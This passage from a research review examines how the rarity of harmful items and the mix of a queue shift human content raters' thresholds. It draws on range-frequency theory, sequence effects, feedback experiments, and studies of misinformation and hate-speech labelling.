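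### Why a majority vote can make it worse

Labelling teams often collect several ratings of each item and take the majority answer, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. That fails when most raters make the same error. Suppose that three raters judge a harmful item independently and that each has a probability p of flagging it. All three flag it with probability p³. Exactly two flag it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the rater who misses it. The majority is therefore right with probability

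p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p, the probability that a single rater is right, leaves

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on 2p − 1. The majority therefore does better than one rater when p is above 0.5 and worse when p is below 0.5.

At 10% prevalence, the students caught 48.9% of the blasts. If every student had that chance of catching each blast, a majority vote of three would catch 48.4% and a majority vote of seven 47.6%. The drop from voting is small because 48.9% is close to half. It would be much larger for raters with a d′ of 2 who set their thresholds to maximise accuracy at 5% prevalence. Each of them would catch 32% of the harmful items, while a majority vote of three would catch 24% and a majority vote of seven 15%.

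Epping and colleagues checked the prediction by drawing random sets of one, three, five and seven judgments of each image. Larger sets produced more misses at 10% prevalence and more false alarms at 90% prevalence. Under almost all other conditions, larger sets produced fewer errors.

Real items also vary in difficulty, so a majority vote can miss more harmful items than a single rater would, even when the average rater is right more than half the time. Suppose half of the harmful items in a queue are blatant and each rater catches them 90% of the time, while the other half are borderline and each rater catches them 30% of the time. One rater catches 60% of the harmful items overall. A majority of seven catches nearly all the blatant ones but only 13% of the borderline ones, or 56% overall. The raters would mostly agree about the borderline items, so a team that measured quality by agreement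 would have little reason to check them.

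## The view that the surrounding items move the answer, not the concept

According to the two views so far, a change in prevalence moves a rater's threshold. Other psychologists think such a change has no special effect, because people always judge an item partly by comparing it with others. On this account, a rater's answer about a borderline post changes with the items around it, while their idea of harm stays the same. If so, raters' thresholds depend on the whole mix of items in the queue and may shift even when prevalence is steady.

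### Range and rank

The best-known theory of this kind is range-frequency theory, which grew out of experiments on how people rate simple things such as the heaviness of weights or the sweetness of lemonade. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes each rating as a compromise between two comparisons:

J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest item to the highest. F is its rank, the share of all the items that lie below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts. Estimates of w are often about 0.5, according to Brown, McCormack and colleagues (2005) in *Identification and bisection of temporal durations and tone frequencies*.

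In one of Parducci's experiments, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents a card, with the larger sums more common. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller sums more common. Both groups averaged 14 cents, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

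The second group was less satisfied overall because most of its wins were near the bottom of its range. Yet a win near the middle of the scale pleased people more in that group, because it was larger than most of the others. Parducci lists ten such comparisons, covering squares, numbers, sweetness and facial expressions as well as money. In all of them, people rated a middling item higher, by 11% to 42% of the scale, when most of the other items were low.

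Brown and colleagues extended the theory to judgments with only two possible answers. They had people classify tones that varied in length or pitch, and found the point at which both answers were equally likely. The more the tones bunched at the low end, the lower that point was. For a harm rater, the equivalent is a lower threshold when most items in the queue are mild.

### How the mix of a queue would move the threshold

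Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, the policy counts anything above 50 as harmful, and items are evenly distributed within each half of the scale. A rater with w = 0.5 flags every item whose J is above 0.5. When half the items are harmful, an item at 50 is halfway up the range and ranks above half the queue, so its J is 0.5 and the threshold is 50.

Now let the harmful share fall to 6% while the range stays the same. The item at 50 is still halfway up the range, but it outranks 94% of the queue, so its J rises to 0.72. To find the new threshold, take an item with a severity of x, somewhere below 50. Its position in the range is x/100 and its rank is 0.94 · x/50. Setting J to 0.5 gives

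0.5 · x/100 + 0.5 · 0.94 · x/50 = 0.5

and x is 34.7. The rater now flags about 35% of the queue, although only 6% of it is harmful. A rater who went by range alone would keep the threshold at 50, and one who went by rank alone would flag half of every queue, however mild it became.

The theory also fits several details of the original dot studies. The threshold depends on the current mix, so an abrupt drop in prevalence should have the same final effect as a gradual one, and a rise should undo that effect. Albrecht and Spektor add that people make the comparison automatically in this theory, which would explain why instructions and payment did so little to prevent the shift.

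Prevalence is only one of the things that matter here. The table gives the threshold for five queues under the same assumptions.

| Queue | Harmful share | Threshold | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Harm becomes rare | 6% | 35 | 35% |
| Harm becomes rare, and no harmless item is above 25 | 6% | 21 | 21% |
| Harm becomes rare, and a filter removes everything above 75 | 6% | 31 | 41% |
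| Harm becomes rare, but the worst items reach 200 | 6% | 42 | 21% |

The last four queues have the same prevalence, yet their thresholds run from 21 to 42. If range-frequency theory is right, a team that records only the prevalence of harm can't predict where its raters will set the threshold. It also needs to know how mild the harmless items are and how bad the worst items are. The fourth row matters most in practice, because many filters are built to catch blatant harm. Such a filter both makes harm rarer and shortens the range, and each change lowers the threshold.

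The last row resembles an experiment by Levari, who was first author on the original studies. In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari extended the range of the rare category while making it rarer, so that the ambiguous items kept the same relative position. According to Albrecht and Spektor, this reduced or eliminated the effect. If rarity alone were enough to widen a concept, the effect should have persisted, because clear instances were still becoming rare.

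How far the range must be extended to restore the threshold depends on w. If w is 0.5, doubling the range in the example raises the threshold only to 42, and returning it to 50 would require a worst item with a severity of more than 800. If w is 0.8, the threshold falls only to about 43 before the range is extended, and a worst item with a severity of about 128 would return it to 50. So if a modest extension removes the whole effect, people must be relying on range more than the usual estimate of w suggests.

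Albrecht and Spektor also raise an objection. Range and rank apply to any scale, so a shift should appear whatever people are judging. But Sean Devine and others found that changing the prevalence of thin bodies biased young women's judgments of body size but not young men's, while changing the prevalence of muscular bodies did bias young men's. What people have learned to care about seems to affect which comparisons they make. Raters might likewise shift on some kinds of harm and not others, and the formula gives no way to predict which.

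### The pull of the last few items

Range-frequency theory does not specify how long an item stays in the set that people compare against. Some researchers think the last few items have the most influence. Stewart and Brown (2004), in *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency*, tested an extreme version of this view, in which people have no lasting memory of how high a "high" tone is and classify each tone only by its difference from a few recent ones. They found that tones up to two places back affected the answer.

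The previous item and the previous answer can have opposite effects on the current answer. Hampton (2017), in *Perceptual contrast and response assimilation in sequential categorization without feedback*, separated these effects by showing students seven images that changed in equal steps from a kitten to a puppy. The students saw one image at a time and labeled it "cat" or "dog" without feedback, and the mix of images stayed the same throughout. Because they answered the middle images inconsistently, Hampton could compare trials that followed the same image but different answers to it.

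Students' answers shifted away from the previous image. When they had just answered "dog", they called a middling image a cat only 20% of the time if the image before it was one step more catlike, but more than 50% of the time if it was three steps more doglike. The previous answer had the opposite effect, and students tended to repeat it whatever the previous image was. In a second experiment, with blends of two celebrities' faces, students chose one of the names 61% of the time after just choosing it and 40% after choosing the other.

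In a queue where harm is rare, these two tendencies would work against each other. A borderline post looks worse after a run of mild ones, which lowers the threshold for calling it harmful, but the rater has also just answered "harmless" many times, which makes another "harmless" more likely.

Robert Wilson (2018) put both tendencies into a model of the original seven studies. Devine and colleagues, who include Wilson, give the equation. In simplified notation, if p is the probability of a "yes", then

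ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · (current item) − b₂ · (recent items) + b₃ · (recent answers)

Here b₀ is the person's general leaning toward "yes". The terms for recent items and recent answers are weighted sums that give older trials progressively less weight. When blue dots become rare, the sum for recent items falls. The model subtracts this sum, so a "blue" answer becomes more likely. The shift is bigger when b₂ is larger relative to b₃.

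The equation has no term for a change in prevalence. Wilson found that these effects occur even when prevalence is fixed, and used people's behaviour under fixed prevalence to predict how far other people's judgements would shift when prevalence fell. The predictions held for colours, faces and research proposals. This is the best evidence that the shift can be explained without a separate mechanism.

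Later results from the same model fit Wilson's argument less well. When Devine and colleagues fitted it to data from their 120 participants, the pull of past answers in the dot task was stronger in the group with falling prevalence than in the stable group. They had assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference suggests that the pull changes with the mix of items, whereas Wilson's argument depends on it staying constant. In the ethics task, the fitted model showed no notable difference between younger and older adults, although only the younger adults' judgments had shifted. The model therefore failed to explain the age difference in the task that most resembles harm rating.

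Hampton also points out that if a person's threshold drifts for some unrelated reason, such as boredom, they will give runs of the same answer, which an analyst could mistake for a habit of repeating oneself. Some of the apparent effect of past answers may therefore result from a moving threshold rather than cause it.

If the model is roughly right, the shift should be short-lived. The estimates for the dot task imply that each past answer counted about half as much as the one after it, so an answer given five dots ago had little influence. If a harm rater's memory were this short, their threshold would follow the last few posts, move several times an hour and reset each morning. But the dots arrive less than a second apart, and nobody has estimated these weights for people who spend minutes on each item.

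Recent items and the overall range of items may both affect a rater's answer. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* cites work by Saarela and colleagues in which each had its own, independent biasing effect on colour judgments.

### Sequence effects in paid annotation

Paid annotators of text show sequence effects too. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed several sets of crowd workers' labels in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* to test whether a worker's answer to one item helped predict their answer to the next, after controlling for a reference answer, which came from experts in most of the tasks.

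Two of the tasks had two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they decided which of two events happened first. Excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout, choosing an answer reduced the odds of choosing it again on the next item by about 17% in the first task and 40% in the second.

Translation scores shifted in the opposite direction when workers used a 100-point scale to rate how well a machine translation captured the meaning of a reference translation. They scored a machine translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. Among reliable workers, the gap shrank by about two thirds between the first and last parts of a batch of 100, perhaps because they were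 still learning to use the scale at the start. Among workers whose scores were rejected for poor quality, the gap was several times larger and did not shrink.

A third kind of task, rating the emotions in news headlines, showed no reliable effect among the more accurate workers. Mathur and colleagues suggest this may be because each worker gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, such as anger.

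These results make it hard to predict the direction of a shift from the surrounding items alone. A run of harmless posts will make harm raters more likely to flag the next one if they behave like the workers who chose between two answers, but will make it seem milder if they behave like the workers who scored translations. The results don't establish that yes-or-no flags produce the first pattern and severity scores the second, because the tasks differed in many other ways. Parducci's participants also used rating scales, and their ratings moved away from the surrounding items.

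The gambler's fallacy is another possible explanation for the pattern in the two-answer tasks, and Mathur and colleagues could not rule it out. Someone who believes that "true" and "false" are equally common may feel that a "true" is due after several "falses". Similarly, a harm rater who expected half the queue to be harmful might start flagging borderline posts after a long harmless run. The fallacy probably doesn't fully explain the dot results, because participants in Levari and colleagues' Study 2 shifted even though they knew that blue dots would become less common.

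### Whether only the answers move

In its simplest form, this view implies that a borderline post looks the same as before and only its label changes. One way to check is to have people judge similarity instead of labelling items. Mühlbauer did this with a triplet task, in which people judged how similar three colours were to one another. A program can use many such judgments to map the colours so that similar ones lie close together. In one condition, the colours came equally from two categories, and in the other, 90% came from one of them. The distances on the maps differed between the conditions, so the mix of colours changed how similar they seemed, even though nobody had to say whether a colour was blue.

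This counts against the idea that only the answers move, but range-frequency theory can accommodate it. In the worked example with 6% harmful items, two items 10 points apart differ in J by 0.14 in the crowded lower half, up from 0.10 in the balanced queue, and by less than 0.06 in the sparse upper half. The theory therefore predicts that people will see finer differences among common items and treat rare ones as more alike. If the distances between Mühlbauer's colours changed in that way, the result supports the theory's account of comparison but undermines the claim that comparison affects only the label.

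Jones, Love and Maddox reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found evidence that the previous trial has both a perceptual effect, in which the last item changes how the current one looks, and a decisional effect, in which the last correct answer biases the choice. Their method relied on feedback that was sometimes misleading, and Hampton argues that this may have disturbed people's decisions on the next trial. Hampton's own experiments, which used no feedback, also found that the previous image and the previous answer had separate effects.

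The distinction affects what a manager of harm raters can fix. A rater who sees posts as before but flags them more readily may respond to a reminder of the written threshold. If a post looks worse after an hour of mild ones, the rater can apply that threshold faithfully and still flag more. Mühlbauer's evidence concerns colours, though, and judging how severe a threat or an insult is may depend more on reasoning about consequences than on perception.

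The two theories that predicted the colour shift in Mühlbauer's experiments were range-frequency theory, in which people compare each item with the whole set, and criterion-setting theory, in which they adjust their threshold a little after each item and so compare it mainly with the last few. Because both theories predicted the shift, its size and time course alone cannot show which comparison people make.

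### A network with a memory

Albrecht and Spektor asked whether a memory for recent items is enough to produce the shift. They trained a small recurrent network, a type of model that carries information forward from one input to the next, on short sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label for each sequence depended on whether its last number was above or below 0.5, with some randomness near the boundary. In the first 500 sequences, the numbers were drawn evenly from the whole range. In the other 500 sequences, 90% of the numbers came from the lower half. They then tested the network on numbers with the same 90–10 split, without giving it the correct labels.

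The network found only 61% of the rare items, but almost all the labels it gave to items it classed as rare were correct. Albrecht and Spektor interpret this as a shift toward the common category, the opposite of prevalence-induced concept change. They got similar results with other network sizes, sequence lengths and training mixes.

The figures also fit a network whose threshold never moved. Albrecht and Spektor describe a rare item as any number of 0.5 or more, which should make about 100 of the 999 test items rare, yet they count 161. Randomness in the labels probably explains the difference. Under their formula, about 7% of the numbers below 0.5 would get the rare label by chance, bringing the total to about 155. A network with its threshold at 0.5 would identify about 60% of the items labelled rare, almost the same as the reported 61%. The simulation is therefore good evidence that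 the network did not widen the rare category, but weak evidence that it narrowed it.

The training also gave the network no reason to compare items, because each label depended only on the last number in the sequence. The result shows that a system can have a memory for recent items without shifting its judgments as people do. It is not evidence against range-frequency theory, in which people use that memory to rank what they see. Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that more complex models might behave differently, and a network with a single memory unit is a poor guide to the large language models that some teams now use as raters. The network also learned from correct labels, which the participants in Levari and colleagues' studies never received.

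## What decides the direction: whether raters learn the right answers

Levari and colleagues gave participants no feedback, while many researchers who found that people miss rare targets gave feedback after every trial. Lyu and colleagues, a team that included Levari and Wolfe, proposed in 2021 that this difference helps determine which way the threshold moves.

### Watching one's answers or one's errors

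People who make a long series of yes-or-no judgments can track how often they say "yes" and, if they get feedback, their errors. Both change when prevalence falls, even if the threshold stays the same. The table shows this for a rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 who judges 1,000 items.

| Prevalence | Items flagged | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 79 | 79 |
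| 5% | 193 | 8 | 151 |

Without feedback, the rater notices that they are flagging less but can't tell whether harm has become rarer or they have become too lenient. If they suspect they have become too lenient, they will start to flag more borderline items. To flag half the queue again, they would have to lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.06.

With feedback, the rater also notices the errors. The share of errors that are false alarms has risen from half to 95%, so the obvious correction is to flag less. A rater who raised the threshold until misses and false alarms were equally common again would stop at about 1.95 and miss nearly half of the harmful items. Lyu and colleagues think people probably make such corrections without conscious thought.

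### Dots and shapes

They first tested the proposal with the blue and purple dots. The analysis covers 51 people, recruited online, who each did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. The share then dropped, unannounced, to 10% for the remaining 400. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. In a pilot version, the shift with feedback was twice as large as the opposite shift without it (standardised effects of 1.2 and 0.6).

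For the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues recruited 48 people and replaced the dots with shapes that ran from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"). Boubas became rare on the same schedule as the blue dots had. With feedback, people again raised their thresholds. Without feedback, they lowered their thresholds, but only if they did that version first. Those who had just finished the version with feedback kept their raised threshold even as Boubas became rare again. The carry-over was weaker in the dot experiment, where people who had started with feedback began the second version with a higher threshold but still lowered it as blue dots became rare.

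The shape experiment suggests that a written policy may not keep raters' threshold fixed. Participants read descriptions of Boubas and Kikis and saw examples of each before they began, yet some still widened the category. However, the examples came from well inside each half of the range, so participants had to place the boundary themselves, as raters must under many harm policies.

Besides revealing errors, feedback taught people where "blue" officially began, because Lyu and colleagues split the colour range in the middle and marked each answer by that split. People without feedback used their own boundaries, which varied. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of learning the boundary from the effect of learning how rare the targets are.

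No one measured whether participants were watching their own "yes" rate, either. Levari's experiment with an extended range is evidence against that part of the proposal, because the shift shrank or disappeared even though people should have noticed themselves saying "yes" less often there too. The comparison theories explain that result better, but they don't explain why feedback reverses the shift.

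### Skin lesions, blood cells and identity photographs

In the largest applied test, Wolfe (2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*) collected judgments from 803 users of a phone app on which people compete to label medical images. The users decided whether each skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block of 80 images contained either 50% or 20% melanomas, and users did not know which. With feedback, their threshold for calling a lesion melanoma was higher in the 20% blocks. Without feedback, the average threshold (criterion c) was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

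Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with blood cells. Novices and professionals raised their thresholds when they got feedback but did not shift them reliably without it. Among novices who began without feedback, c fell from 0.04 to −0.09. Levari and colleagues would predict a change in that direction, but this one was too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 13. According to Caruso and colleagues, Song and Wolfe (2024) also found a low-prevalence effect for road hazards only when people got feedback.

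Other researchers have used a task like a passport check, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that prevalence affected people's answers only when they got feedback on every trial. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found the same with photographs taken at least six months apart. With harder pairs, which included a selfie at least a year old, they found that prevalence affected the threshold even without feedback. Each of these two experiments had fewer than 90 students across nine conditions, so the difference between their results may be noise.

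*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports a larger project of three experiments with more than 2,200 people in total, including police officers, security guards, bartenders and others who check IDs for a living. In each experiment, the effect of prevalence on the threshold depended on feedback, and the professionals behaved much like everyone else. Some participants had to look at the pair again after an error and consider what they had overlooked. This did not reliably keep their thresholds from shifting, which suggests that explaining errors to harm raters may not be enough to stop their thresholds from rising.

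In most of these tasks, removing feedback stopped the threshold from rising but did not clearly lower it. One reason may be that feedback sets a threshold that people keep until they have grounds to change it. The blood-cell novices who began with feedback finished that version at 20% prevalence, then judged 120 cells without feedback, half of them blasts. Their c was 0.83 over the first 60 cells and 0.91 over the last 60, so they did not lower their threshold even though blasts had become more common. Someone with a d′ of 0.7, roughly the novices' level, and a c of 0.9 would catch only about 30% of the blasts.

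Wolfe found that such effects can carry over to later blocks. A block with feedback at 20% prevalence raised the threshold in a person's next block, and one at 50% lowered it. The effect remained after more than two hours, and Wolfe saw no sign of fading over longer gaps, some of them days long. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. But carry-over can't fully explain the missing drop, because there was no reliable drop in people's first blocks either.

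In visual search, feedback usually affects the size of the shift. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in experiments with trial-by-trial feedback than in those without it, by g = 0.97 (95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86). Because the average rise across all the experiments was 1.80, the average without feedback should be at least about 0.8, so people who search without feedback still tend to raise their thresholds. The estimate is imprecise, and experiments with and without feedback may have differed in other ways. Cox's letter search is a closer comparison because two groups of about 100 people did the same task. In that experiment, feedback determined which kind of error became more common.

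### What people know when nobody corrects them

Two results don't fit a simple rule about feedback. Trueblood's students missed more of the rare blast cells when they got no feedback, and participants in Levari and colleagues' Study 2 widened what they counted as "blue" despite a warning.

The 2025 blood-cell study supports the idea that knowing the prevalence explains the first result. Its novices saw cells from the same collection as Trueblood's students and also practised with feedback, but nobody told them the proportion of blasts. Without feedback, their thresholds hardly moved. The comparison isn't exact, since blasts fell to 10% for most of Trueblood's students and only to 20% for the others.

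A study of face matching supports the same conclusion. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021) showed 769 people 50 pairs of photographs, with no feedback until the end and no hint of how many pairs matched. People leaned toward whichever answer was rare. In a second experiment, Davis and colleagues told 841 other people which kind of pair was in the majority, or that the two kinds were about equally common. These people recognised 70% of the matching pairs when matches were rare, compared with 80% when half the pairs matched. They recognised mismatching pairs about equally well whether mismatches were rare (85%) or made up half the pairs (86%). The people in the second experiment were better at recognising faces than most of those in the first, so the information was not the only difference between the experiments.

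The table compares tasks in which people got no feedback as they worked.

| Task | What people knew about the boundary | What they knew about prevalence | Threshold for the rare category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots, with a warning | Their own idea of blue | Blue would become less common | Lowered |
| Shapes, before any feedback | Descriptions and clear examples | Nobody told them it would fall | Lowered |
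| Face pairs, first experiment | Same person or not | Nothing | Lowered |
| Blood cells, 2025 novices | Practice with feedback | Nothing | No reliable change |
| Blood cells, Trueblood's students | Practice with feedback | The exact proportion | Raised |
| Face pairs, second experiment | Same person or not | Which kind was in the majority | Raised for matches, little change for mismatches |

The direction may depend on whether people have learned an external standard, a boundary that someone else has fixed and that they know how to apply. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues noted that people lower their threshold most reliably when they have no feedback, no knowledge of prevalence and no clear standard. They added that nobody had systematically compared tasks with and without a clear standard. On this view, people who notice they are answering "yes" less often will conclude that targets have become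 rarer if they trust their own judgment, and that they are making mistakes if they don't.

A study of hip X-rays gives this idea some support. Zhang and colleagues asked doctors and medical students to look for fractures in sets where either 80% or 20% of the images showed one, and gave no feedback during the task. Specialists who deal with hip fractures had a higher threshold in the 20% set than in the 80% set (c = 0.05 vs. −0.07), while everyone else had a lower threshold in the 20% set (−0.11 vs. 0.00). The difference between the groups' shifts was just significant (p = 0.04), but neither group's shift was significant by itself. The specialists also knew from their work how often a hip is broken, so the result can't separate the effect of having learned what counts as a fracture from the effect of knowing how common fractures are.

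There is stronger evidence that a standard is not enough. Cox's participants knew the difference between a T and an L, yet they made more false alarms without feedback. Davis and colleagues' first experiment included 317 "super-recognisers", people in about the top 2% for face recognition. Their d′ was 3.2, almost twice that of the other participants, but their threshold shift was not reliably different. The blood-cell novices had practised until they were 80% accurate, but they did not raise their thresholds until feedback showed them that blasts had become rare.

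A better explanation may be that people have two kinds of doubt: they can be unsure what an item is, or unsure where the category ends. Knowing the prevalence helps with the first kind. Someone who can't tell whether two photographs show the same person can reason that most pairs do. But people can see a bluish-purple dot clearly, and the rarity of blue dots gives them little reason not to call it blue. This would explain why a warning did so little in the dot study. Feedback helps with both because people learn from it where the boundary is and how often items fall on each side.

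Harm raters have both kinds of uncertainty. A rater may not know whether a message is a joke or a threat, or may fully understand an insult but not know whether the policy covers it. If this explanation is right, a rater who knows that harm is rare will become more inclined to read the message as a joke, but may still become stricter about the insult.

### The feedback that harm raters get

Harm raters may get feedback from gold items, audits or appeals, or none at all. The experiments on feedback did not use harm raters, so any prediction about how feedback or its absence would affect them is an inference.

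Without feedback, raters' threshold should drop or stay the same as harm becomes rare. A drop is more likely if they have had little training and the policy is vague. Raters who trained on items with agreed answers are more likely to keep the threshold they learned. If half of the training items were harmful, they will probably start with a lower threshold than if 20% were. Telling raters that almost everything in the queue is harmless could raise their threshold, even without feedback.

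Gold items are items with agreed answers that a team mixes into a queue to train or score its raters. Showing raters the right answer straight after each gold item is the closest arrangement to trial-by-trial feedback, but it covers only a small part of the queue. Suppose 50 items in every 1,000 are gold and 5% of them are harmful, as in the rest of the queue. A rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 will learn of seven or eight false alarms and usually no misses, which should push the threshold up. If half of the gold items were harmful, the rater would learn of about four errors of each kind.

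It is uncertain whether such sparse feedback is enough to move a threshold. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of intermittent feedback were unknown. In later search experiments by Becker and colleagues, the extra trials with feedback did not change the decision threshold. When gold items only produce a score for the rater's manager, the rater gets no feedback.

In an audit, a senior reviewer checks a sample of a rater's past decisions, and the rater usually gets a summary some time later. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a score at the end of each block of trials. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such scores on the threshold (a difference of 0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.55), but all six estimates with block scores came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the low-prevalence effect may depend on implicit learning, which delayed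 feedback disrupts. If so, raters who get only a monthly accuracy figure should behave much like raters who get no feedback.

The content of the summary may matter more than its timing. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota in which people searched mammograms and got scores for each block that exaggerated their misses. These people lowered their thresholds so far that the usual effect reversed. An audit report that lists every missed threat could similarly lower harm raters' thresholds, while one that lists only wrongful removals could raise them.

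A user may appeal when a rater wrongly removes a post, but nobody appeals when a rater lets a harmful one through, so appeals reveal only one kind of error. Weatherford and colleagues noted in 2020 that ID checkers are in the same position. A person they wrongly turn away can produce another document, but one who gets in with a borrowed ID doesn't come back to tell them. Wolfe describes an experiment by Han and Dobbins (2008) that shows how misleading feedback about one kind of error can shift people's thresholds. People raised their thresholds when falsely told that their misses were correct, and lowered them when falsely told that their false alarms were correct.

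Appeals should therefore raise the threshold at any prevalence, and more strongly as harm becomes rarer. For the rater in the first table, the share of flags that are wrong rises from 16% to 78% when prevalence falls from 50% to 5%. If a fixed share of wrongly flagged users appeal, successful appeals nearly double while the number of flags falls by more than half. But appeals can take days and may not reach the rater who made the decision, so their effect may be much weaker than that of laboratory feedback. User reports about harmful posts that stayed up would lower the threshold.

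No users can appeal the decisions of a person who rates chatbot replies for a red team. A platform moderator and a red-team rater could therefore start with the same policy and threshold, but as harm becomes rare, the moderator could flag fewer borderline items and the red-team rater could flag more.

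## Whether the effect carries over to judgments of harmful text

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of hateful, toxic or unsafe items in a queue and measured the effect on raters' thresholds. The closest are several experiments that varied the share of false news or false statements. Research on hate speech labelling has looked at order and consistency instead.

### False news

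People are more likely to miss a false headline when false headlines are rare. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors on whichever kind was less common, and made those errors faster. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a later paper on the same work, adds a replication with incentives. Both papers use a computational model to trace the errors to people's first intuitions, which act like an estimate of how much of the news is true. This estimate partly persists when people move to a feed with a different mix.

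*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies in which people judged whether statements were true. Either 70% or 30% of the statements were false. The table covers statements that the researchers classed as known and that participants saw for the first time.

| Study | False statements called false (70% false) | False statements called false (30% false) | True statements called false (70% false) | True statements called false (30% false) |
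|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 81% | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 81% | 71% | 24% | 19% |

In each study, both rates are lower when false statements are rarer, as expected if raters raised their threshold. If we treat each group as a single rater, c is higher by about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25 in the three studies, while d′ is only slightly lower. These shifts are small compared with the change in c of about 1.06 that would maximize accuracy for a rater with a d′ of 1.6.

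Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in an online experiment with 499 people. Those who had just read several false health and science claims were more likely to call later claims false.

Another pair of online experiments gives less support. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines, with 17% to 83% of them false. Higher shares of false news reduced trust in the news. Altay and colleagues also wrote in the title of their 2023 preprint that higher shares fuel "skepticism in news judgment", but they replaced this with a mention of overconfidence in the published title. Each person rated only about 18 headlines, which may be too few for a threshold to move much.

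These results probably apply to raters who look for misinformation. They are a weaker guide to how raters judge hate speech or unsafe chatbot replies, because there raters are often unsure what the policy covers, and knowing that harm is rare doesn't tell them.

### Hate speech labels

People who label hate speech seem to flag less as they go on. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 American crowd workers, who each labelled a batch of 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Workers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

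Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, but context could also explain the drop. Workers called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 56% offensive, far more than most people see in ordinary reading. After a dozen vicious tweets, a merely rude one may seem mild. This would resemble Levari and colleagues' Study 5, in which people called fewer dots blue once blue dots became common.

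An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the share of hateful tweets. In a batch of mostly mild tweets, fatigue should still reduce flagging, while contrast should increase it. Beck and colleagues instead sorted tweets into batches at random, so the share of hateful tweets did not systematically change within a batch or differ between batches.

Another problem is that all 15 workers who labelled a given tweet saw it in the same position, after the same other tweets. So nobody can check whether workers would have judged the same tweet differently if it had come late or followed something worse. The drop comes from comparing different tweets, with only 60 in each position.

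This also makes the drop less certain than the reported margin of error suggests. That margin, about ±1.4 points for hate speech, appears to treat all 44,550 labels as independent. But if a few especially hateful tweets landed early by chance, all 15 labels of each would add to the apparent decline. If the share of workers who call a tweet hateful had a standard deviation of 25 points across tweets, the margin would be about ±3.3 points, and a drop of 2.8 points could easily be chance. The larger drop in "offensive" labels would be harder to explain by chance. Beck and colleagues say that a failure of randomisation could have produced the declines.

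Annotators also change their labels when they see the same item again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, measured how consistently people labelled hate speech over time and across English and German. Overall, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was significantly lower than annotation projects usually assume. Switching language did not reduce consistency, although the researchers had expected it to.

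Low consistency does not show that a threshold has moved. Take a borderline post that a rater flags half the time, so that two independent labels agree half the time. If the rater's threshold rises before the second reading and the chance of a flag drops to 31%, the labels still agree half the time, because

0.5 · 0.31 + 0.5 · 0.69 = 0.5

With a fixed threshold, the rater goes from "harmful" to "harmless" 25% of the time and from "harmless" to "harmful" 25% of the time. After the threshold rises, these figures are 35% and 15%. The direction of the disagreements changes but the total stays at 50%, so a team that records only how often raters agree with themselves could miss the shift.

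One annotator has described something like a contrast effect in their own scoring. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Two of the annotators rescored 250 of the texts four months later. In an interview afterwards, one said that seeing several subjective texts in a row might have led them to look for signs of objectivity, and so to score the next text as more objective. A harm rater with the same tendency would rate a post as milder after a run of severe ones.

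This is one annotator's impression, and the task had nothing to do with harm. The scores don't show whether the annotator was right. Each annotator's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's second scores (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42), which could have happened if the new mix of texts shifted both annotators' scoring in the same direction. But Gailit and colleagues chose 220 of the 250 texts because the first scores conflicted, so those first scores were unusually erratic.

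### Professional moderators

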